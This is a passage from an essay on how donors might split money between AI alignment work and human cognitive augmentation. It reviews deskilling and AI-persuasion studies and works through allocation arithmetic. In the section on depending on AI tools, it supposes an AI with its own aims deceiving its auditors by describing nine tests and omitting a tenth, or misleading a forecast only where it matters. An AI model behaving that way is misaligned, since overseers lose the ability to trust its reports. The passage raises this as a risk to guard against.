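Fischer and colleagues found that students who could consult the tutor at any time did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own, which is evidence against rationing help. Students with a reward at stake may have good reason to use a tutor to learn, whereas a bored pupil or a paid survey participant has good reason to ask for the answer. If so, the same tool could help a motivated researcher and harm a reluctant one.

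These experiments mostly show people failing to learn something new. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors detected precancerous growths in 28% of these colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% afterwards. That fall is worrying, but the study was not a randomised trial, and other changes during those months may have contributed to it.

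Much of the public alarm came from a smaller experiment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people while they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, and many of its members struggled to quote from what they had just written. But less brain activity is expected when people do less of the writing, and it is not a sign of damage. Only 18 people came back for the session in which participants switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided, too few to support claims about lasting harm.

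### Learning to check a machine's work

Programming gives a closer parallel to AI safety, because people already have to check AI-written code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to learn an unfamiliar code library by completing two tasks in up to 35 minutes. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood how the library worked and could find faults in code.

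Programmers with the AI assistant scored about 50% and those without it about 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, slightly less than the roughly 17 points these scores imply. The largest difference was on finding and fixing errors. The control group had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to correct them. The assistant did not save significant time on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, four people in the control group ran out of time, and nobody with AI did.

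Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways people used the assistant. The groups that left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. The groups that asked it to explain ideas, or asked it questions about the code it had produced, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven members, so these figures suggest a pattern but don't establish it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the study is unlikely to have exaggerated the harm for commercial reasons.

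Later experiments had similar results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, made people more productive but harmed their understanding. Stanford SCALE summarises an experiment by Bergh and colleagues in which students scored 89% on coding with ChatGPT and 69% without it. On recall quizzes afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the other group 53%, and the gap was just as wide two days later. Better design may help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people left less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback encouraging them to reflect on how they think.

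Software that weakens thinking could undermine the hope that augmentation might keep people able to judge what AI systems produce. New safety researchers learn to find errors partly by making them. If they hand their first two years of coding and analysis to an AI assistant, the field may publish more in those years but later have fewer people who can tell when an automated result is wrong.

### An adviser that can persuade

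Skill is little use to people if the tool can talk them out of a correct view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI can change minds, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much more opinions moved than they did after a chat about a neutral subject.

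| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 points |

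The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

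The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied, and false claims contributed as much as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

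When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an adviser that someone consults every day, or an official who signs an agreement an hour after the chat.

These experiments show that users cannot judge an assistant by how informed they feel afterwards. Nobody in them had asked for advice, so they do not show that an ordinary assistant misleads its users. The speed and detail that make an assistant useful also make it persuasive when it is wrong. Designers could make it slower and briefer, but participants in the experiments then felt they had learned less. A fact-checker running during the conversation might be better, provided it did not make the same errors as the assistant.

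Warning people about AI's limits does not seem to be enough to stop them accepting its mistakes. In a trial by Puppart and Aru that Stanford SCALE summarises, people accepted 56% of ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. A short lesson on the limits of AI lowered this to 49%, not a significant change, and made people reject more of the good advice. Another trial on the list, by Lai and colleagues, tested a deliberately biased assistant. On fact-checking, investment and coding tasks, people did at least as well with it as with a neutral or ordinary one, perhaps because it gave them something to argue with, but they found it less helpful.

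### Depending on the systems in doubt

Tools built on AI are a weak hedge against the failure of alignment work, because they need the AI to be honest and accurate. Suppose alignment work has a 60% chance of success, and an AI adviser has a 90% chance of being trustworthy if it succeeds and a 30% chance if it fails. A donor who judged the adviser by its overall 66% chance of being trustworthy (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) would overrate it as a hedge, because a hedge is needed only if alignment work fails, and the chance is then 30%. Iodised salt doesn't have this weakness, because its effect on a child's brain development doesn't depend on whether alignment work succeeds.

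The danger is greatest when people use a tool to decide whether AI is safe. A system with its own aims could shape the advice it gives its auditors, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues mention. It could deceive them simply by describing nine tests accurately and at length and leaving out a tenth.

Some tools leave people less dependent on AI than others. People can score an AI forecaster on hundreds of past questions before relying on it, although a deceptive system might mislead them only on the question that mattered. They can check a treaty inspector's report against satellite pictures. They have no comparable test for advice on moral philosophy. Developers can also build tools on older models that are too weak to deceive anyone systematically, or write ordinary software that stores an argument and shows which of its premises have changed. Both options give up some capability for independence.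 They would work especially well during a halt to AI development, when older models would no longer be falling behind.

### What companies would build anyway

Most of the assistants in these trials ran on commercial models. Companies have strong reasons to improve forecasting, tutoring and coding tools, and donors cannot match their spending. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that market forces will produce many valuable tools soon after they become possible. A donation is therefore best measured by how much sooner it makes a tool available.

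Suppose a donor spends $3 million on a forecasting assistant that a company would have released three months later. Each month gained costs $1 million. If the donor instead spends the money on treaty-verification software that nobody else would have built for two years, each month costs $125,000, but it may still be worth less if no government wants the software. Newer models can also make a funded tool obsolete, in which case the grant was worthwhile only if the tool did something important first. A benchmark that helps developers make models better at negotiation may also improve other abilities, including ones the donor would rather have delayed.

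Testing may be the most neglected work. Customers pay for tools that they can see working well, but few can tell how a tool affects their unaided skill. In the trial by Lai and colleagues, people gave lower ratings to assistants that helped them at least as much as the others. A company that made its product better for its users' judgement might therefore lose them to a rival. A donor could fund trials in which officials or safety researchers use an assistant for six months, then work without it, and then use a version with errors the experimenters have planted. Such a trial would measure all three effects on people whose decisions about AI matter, and it would produce results within a year.

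## Dividing a budget between alignment work and human capacity

A donor who wants only to lower the total risk of catastrophe should give each dollar to whatever lowers that risk most. This can mean splitting the budget between alignment work and augmentation, but the split has no value in itself.

### Why spreading the money is not a goal in itself

A donor trying to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in risk just because it is more certain, since cutting the risk from 20% to 19% saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 10% to 9%. People saving for retirement do have a reason to spread their money, because losing all of it would hurt them far more than doubling it would help. Suppose each $10 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if it goes to alignment and by 0.01 points if it goes to augmentation, however much the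 donor has already given. Putting $100 million into alignment lowers the risk by 0.2 points, while an even split lowers it by 0.15. The split makes the donor less likely to have achieved nothing, but it leaves the risk 0.05 points higher.

Hedging still matters because the expected reduction in risk depends on how often augmentation would succeed when alignment work fails. Suppose alignment work and augmentation each have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. That chance is 10% if augmentation succeeds only when alignment work does, and 20% if it succeeds only when alignment work fails. So a donor should estimate what augmentation would achieve in the cases where alignment work fails, and compare that with other uses of the money.

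*Worldview Diversification*, which Holden Karnofsky (2016) wrote as head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a different reason for splitting a budget. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs, partly about values, that favours a certain kind of giving. He wanted the foundation to put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, partly because nobody can convincingly weigh the suffering of farm animals against the survival of future generations.

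Karnofsky's argument for separate budgets hardly applies here, because alignment work and augmentation aim at the same result. A donor who thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is too hard for anyone alive to solve can multiply augmentation's value in that case by 0.2, multiply its value otherwise by 0.8, and add the two. The argument better supports a separate health budget for iodised salt and lead removal.

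The highest estimate on a donor's list tends to be too high, especially when the estimates are rough. Estimates for strong augmentation come mostly from its supporters, and nobody has tested them, which is a reason to lower them before comparing options.

### Diminishing returns and the logarithmic rule

Splitting the budget makes sense if each investment becomes less productive as it grows. In *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that each doubling of total spending on research often adds about the same benefit. One reason is that nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. Suppose the cost of solving it is equally likely to lie in any of the six tenfold ranges between $1 million and $1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 5, whether from $30 million to $60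 million or from $1.85 billion to $3.7 billion.

The best split follows from this pattern. Let *x* be the total spending on an investment, and let *w* be its weight, meaning how much the risk falls when that spending grows by a fixed proportion. For three investments, the total benefit is

*w*₁ ln *x*₁ + *w*₂ ln *x*₂ + *w*₃ ln *x*₃

One more dollar for the first investment adds *w*₁/*x*₁, and likewise for the others. If one of these ratios were higher than the rest, moving a dollar there would lower the risk further. At the best split, the three ratios are therefore equal, so spending is proportional to weight:

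share of investment 1 = *w*₁ ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

An investment with a quarter of the total weight gets a quarter of the money. If the weight depends on something uncertain, such as when AGI arrives, the donor uses the expected weight, calculated by multiplying the weight in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results.

Some funders already apply the principle of equal ratios without assuming a logarithmic curve. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new platform where several donors coordinate their giving. Everyone draws a curve for each applicant showing how much they value extra funding, and the donors take turns funding whatever is still worth most to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed the method.

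### A worked example

The weights below are invented. They compare alignment work, software that helps people think, and slow biological investments such as embryo selection.

| Investment | AGI within 10 years | In 10 to 30 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Thinking tools | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow biological investments | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Alignment money spent today is worth less if AGI is far off, because people working long before a danger arrives understand it poorly and may study the wrong version of it, as Toby Ord argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). Ord made exceptions for early work that sets a field's direction, attracts more people to it or improves the workers' abilities, which augmentation would do in an extreme form.

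Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time*, added that more people will probably work on these risks in future. They can deal with later dangers, but only people working now can deal with dangers that come soon, so today's donors should favour early scenarios even if those are fairly unlikely. This argument lowers every weight in the last column. The biological weight falls least because a donor in 2045 can still pay for research on an AGI expected in 2050, but it will be too late to pay for children who would be adults by then.

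Suppose a donor gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 25% chance in 10 to 30 years and a 15% chance later. The expected weights are:

- alignment work: 0.6 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 3 = 7.95
- thinking tools: 0.6 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 2.45
- slow biological investments: 0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.85

They add up to 11.25, so alignment work gets 7.95/11.25, or about 71%. The next table gives the full split for this donor, for one who expects AGI later, and for two of the forecasts discussed earlier. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

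| Forecast | Chance within 10 years, 10 to 30, later | Alignment work | Thinking tools | Slow biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI probably soon | 60%, 25%, 15% | 71% | 22% | 8% |
| AGI probably late | 20%, 30%, 50% | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Brendan Halstead | 85%, 14%, 1% | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 15%, 33%, 52% | 56% | 18% | 27% |

The experts' 52% includes a 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. If AGI poses no risk in that case, the 20% should be excluded, and the biological share falls from 27% to 22%.

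Alignment work gets the most in every row because the invented weights favour it, and a donor who chose different weights would get a different split. Halving both biological weights cuts biology's share to 4% if AGI is probably soon and 14% if it is probably late. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks alignment is far too hard for today's researchers and has little hope for software, might divide every weight for alignment work and thinking tools by ten. Slow biology would then get 45% of the money even if AGI is probably soon. A donor's view of how hard alignment is can therefore affect the split more than their view of when AGI will arrive.

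### What everyone else is spending

These shares describe what the whole world should spend. A single donor should look at what others already fund and fill the largest gap.

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, keeps the best public count of AI safety donations in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It estimates a total of about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but that money covers other catastrophic risks too. The total also counts some grants twice and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Those teams may be small, as Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

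The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds and set aside about a tenth of that, $2 million to $4 million, for self-enhancement. Its main round alone then recommended $63 million. If the self-enhancement round distributes the amount estimated, it will account for only about 4% of the year's money. The Fund promised recommendations by the end of November, and Manifund found none published as of November 1.

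The final amount could be higher. In the main round, one set of evaluators had an expected budget of $2 million to $4 million but recommended $31 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, a 2024 round on safeguards built into computer chips was estimated at $1 million to $4 million and distributed $4.1 million. The Fund can also pay for related work outside its special round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a reproductive biology start-up that competed with AI safety groups for the money.

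| Area | Approximate money |
|---|---|
| Education worldwide, public and private | More than $5 trillion a year |
| Donations for AI safety and related risks | $1.85 billion in 2026 |
| Brain implants: Neuralink and Merge Labs | $900 million in one funding round each |
| Embryo editing: Preventive | $30 million raised |
| Self-enhancement round | $2 million to $4 million in 2026 |

Education already receives by far the most funding. If returns are logarithmic, education would need about 2,700 times the weight of alignment work for the next dollar to do as much good there. Donors should therefore leave general schooling to governments and consider only narrow gaps, such as scholarships for gifted teenagers in poor countries.

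### The third person or the 3,000th

Benson-Tilsen argues that augmentation is neglected by comparing the 3,000th person working on AI safety with the third working to speed up augmentation. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety that year, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter thought the true number was probably well above this because the estimate left out dozens of organisations. If the estimate is right and the field keeps growing by 40% a year, it will reach 3,000 people in 2028.

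The exact number of people in AI safety matters little. If returns are logarithmic, the *n*th person in a field adds *w*/*n*, where *w* is the field's weight. The third person in augmentation therefore adds more than the 3,000th in alignment unless alignment has over 1,000 times the weight of augmentation. If there are 1,100 people in AI safety, the threshold is 367 times. In the example where AGI is probably soon, alignment's weight is only about nine times that of slow biology.

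Benson-Tilsen also explains how sensible donors could neglect augmentation. If each correctly concludes that alignment is more important and gives everything to it without checking what others fund, augmentation gets almost nothing. He calls this a collective mistake. The argument is good because it can be right even if alignment is much more important.

However, he counts only people who work on augmentation because they worry about AI. Stem cell biologists, fertility companies and implant engineers also bring augmentation closer, whatever their reasons. The table shows how much the answer changes with the amount of existing work counted. Each figure is the value of the next dollar spent on slow biology divided by the value of the next dollar spent on alignment work, using the invented weights and assuming $1.85 billion of existing alignment spending.

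| Existing relevant spending on slow biology | AGI probably soon | AGI probably late | Halstead's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 66 | 268 | 12 |
| $33 million | 6 | 24 | 1.1 |
| $200 million | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The next dollar should go to augmentation, even on Halstead's forecast, if only $33 million of existing work is counted, but to alignment in every column if $1 billion is counted. Much of the money in fertility medicine pays for treating patients, which does nothing to solve the epigenomic problem. A donor who wants to fund that neglected step should count only the spending on it, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

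The $3 million row is the least reliable because a logarithmic curve makes the first dollar in an empty field almost infinitely valuable, when a dollar is too little to fund any biological research. Small sums can pay for a literature review or a well-chosen experiment, which are the projects the table favours at that level.

Alignment work is not short of good projects either. The website grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 were among the endorsed projects, another 58 went unfunded. Funding those at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost about $1.8 million. That is less than the self-enhancement round and a thousandth of all AI safety donations, so the gap probably has more to do with how donations are organised than with a shortage of money.

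Much more money may be coming. The news site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, and 5% of the resulting $37 billion went to AI safety, spending on safety would double. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then do half as much good as it does now.

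Augmentation could also stop being neglected. Manifund lists Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen among the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. If 10% of that, about $4.5 million, went to augmentation, it would exceed the maximum the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned for its special round.

### Complements and experiments

Splitting the budget can also help when two investments depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a long halt to AI development, and a 10% chance that augmentation would solve alignment during it. The chance of getting both is 1%. A donor can add ten percentage points to either chance, or five to each. Putting everything into one raises the chance of getting both to 2% (20% × 10%), while splitting raises it to 2.25% (15% × 15%). Splitting is better even though returns to each investment are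 constant.

The calculation supports dividing money between augmentation and campaigns for a halt, the combination Yudkowsky and Soares want, but not between augmentation and any other kind of AI safety work.

Donors can also split their money in order to learn. Suppose $1 million spent on alignment produces one unit of benefit. A certain augmentation method has a 10% chance of producing five units per million dollars and a 90% chance of producing none. On average it produces half a unit, so a donor who had to choose now would put all $100 million into alignment, for 100 units. But suppose a $2 million study would reveal whether the method works. The donor would then expect

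0.1 × 98 × 5 + 0.9 × 98 × 1 = 137 units

The study is worth funding if the chance of a favourable result is above about 0.5%. This is the best argument for small grants to augmentation now, even from donors who think it will probably fail. But the argument holds only if donors get the results in time to redirect their remaining money. Checking which intelligence genes stay active in adult brain tissue could take a year or two. Finding out whether edited children grow up healthy takes decades, so today's donors could not justify funding the first large programmes as experiments.

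### If returns follow another curve

The logarithmic rule is a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard a problem is, but the true curve might be flatter or steeper. Suppose the value of the next dollar is *w*/*x*^*k*. Returns are logarithmic if *k* is 1 and never diminish if *k* is 0. For any positive *k*, the best amount to spend on each option is proportional to *w*^(1/*k*).

| How fast returns diminish | Alignment, tools and biology if AGI is probably soon | If AGI is probably late |
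|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*k* = 0) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Slowly (*k* = 0.5) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 77%, 8%, 15% |
| Logarithmically (*k* = 1) | 71%, 22%, 8% | 57%, 18%, 25% |
| Fast (*k* = 2) | 53%, 29%, 17% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

Someone who expects AGI soon would give slow biological augmentation between 0% and 17% of the budget, depending on how quickly returns on alignment funding diminish, which nobody has measured. A donor could get some evidence by asking alignment groups how much they achieved with their most recent funding increase compared with earlier ones.

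Returns can also increase at first. Suppose a programme to make eggs from stem cells achieves nothing until it has spent $100 million. A donor who gave it $8 million from a $100 million budget would waste that money unless others supplied the remaining $92 million. The donor should either join with others to reach $100 million or give nothing beyond the cost of finding out whether the programme is feasible. Joint platforms such as Lightcone Commons make it easier to find other donors.

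### If augmentation may do harm

The example so far assumes that augmentation never raises the risk from AI. If augmentation has a chance *h* of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, its expected weight is multiplied by (1 − 2*h*).

| Chance that augmentation does harm | Biological share if AGI is probably soon | If AGI is probably late |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 25% |
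| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 40% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0% |

Early harm matters more to a donor who expects AGI soon. Slow biology has a weight of 0 within the first ten years, but a large programme might lead rival governments to hurry their AI projects. If this lowered the weight to −1.4, a seventh the size of alignment's weight, the harm would cancel slow biology's entire expected benefit. For a donor who thinks AGI will probably come late, the weight would have to fall to about −11.5 to cancel it.

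A grant to augmentation can also damage a donor's other work. A commenter on *New cause area* warned that repeatedly discussing anything close to eugenics hurts the effective altruism movement's reputation, undermines its health projects in poor countries and drives away people who would otherwise join. If such a controversy cost alignment work 1% of its $1.85 billion, the loss would slightly outweigh the benefit of raising relevant spending on slow biology from $33 million to $36 million, using the weights for early AGI. The 1% is a guess, and Benson-Tilsen thinks donors exaggerate the taboo. A donor could reduce the risk by funding science with an ordinary medical purpose and keeping the grant separate from organisations that depend on public trust.

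A donor who can't tell whether a project will help or harm can also ask outsiders for advice. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine organisations to advise on grants whose effects were disputed, and asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals. The panel can't block a grant, but it can warn a funder that has become too attached to an idea.

### How good a hedge is each investment?

A good hedge against the failure of alignment work would take effect quickly, be large enough to matter, have little chance of making things worse, and still work when alignment research does not. The judgements in the table are rough.

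| Investment | Lag | Possible effect on AI risk | Danger of harm | Does it fail together with alignment work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood health | 20 to 30 years | Very small | Low | Yes, if AGI comes early |
| Scholarships and recruitment | Months to 10 years | Small to moderate | Some recruits may build AGI | Yes, if alignment is too hard for people alive today |
| Training in judgement | Months | Small | Low | Mostly no |
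| Strong embryo methods | 30 years or more | Possibly very large | Considerable | Yes, if AGI comes early |
| Strong adult methods | Unknown, perhaps decades | Possibly large | Considerable | Yes, if AGI comes early |
| Thinking tools built on AI | Months to a few years | Small to moderate | Moderate | Often, because they need trustworthy AI |

No investment does well in every column. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40%. Of this, 30 percentage points come from scenarios where AGI arrives before anyone has finished the alignment research, and 10 come from scenarios where there is plenty of time but alignment is too hard for anyone now alive. Strong embryo methods can reduce only those 10 points. If they have a 30% chance of being ready in time and a 30% chance of solving the problem once ready, the complete programme lowers the risk by 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points. That is a large benefit,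 but one donor would fund only part of the programme. Thinking tools that prevented 2% of the catastrophes in the 30-point group would lower the risk by 0.6 points, probably for much less money.

Training officials to judge probabilities is the most straightforward hedge in the table because it is fast, cheap and doesn't depend on AI being honest. Its benefit is small, since it improves forecasts only slightly and a better forecast lowers risk only if it changes a decision. Methods that greatly increase adult intelligence would be the best hedge if a working one arrived within ten years, so studying whether they are possible looks like a better use of a first million dollars than another attempt to improve embryo selection.

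Donors who think AGI may come late also have the simpler option of saving some of their money. At a real return of 5% a year, $10 million grows to about $27 million in 20 years, which the donor can then spend on whatever alignment work has turned out to be useful. Saving doesn't risk starting a race or require anyone to guess now which biology will work. But embryo research pays off only after children grow up, and more money later can't make up for a late start, so saving is a better substitute for funding alignment work than for funding embryo research.

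The donor should keep those savings, meant for a future where AGI arrives late, in something other than AI shares. TNW points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Donors whose wealth is in those companies will be richest if AI advances quickly and poorest if it stalls for decades, which is when slow augmentation would be most useful.
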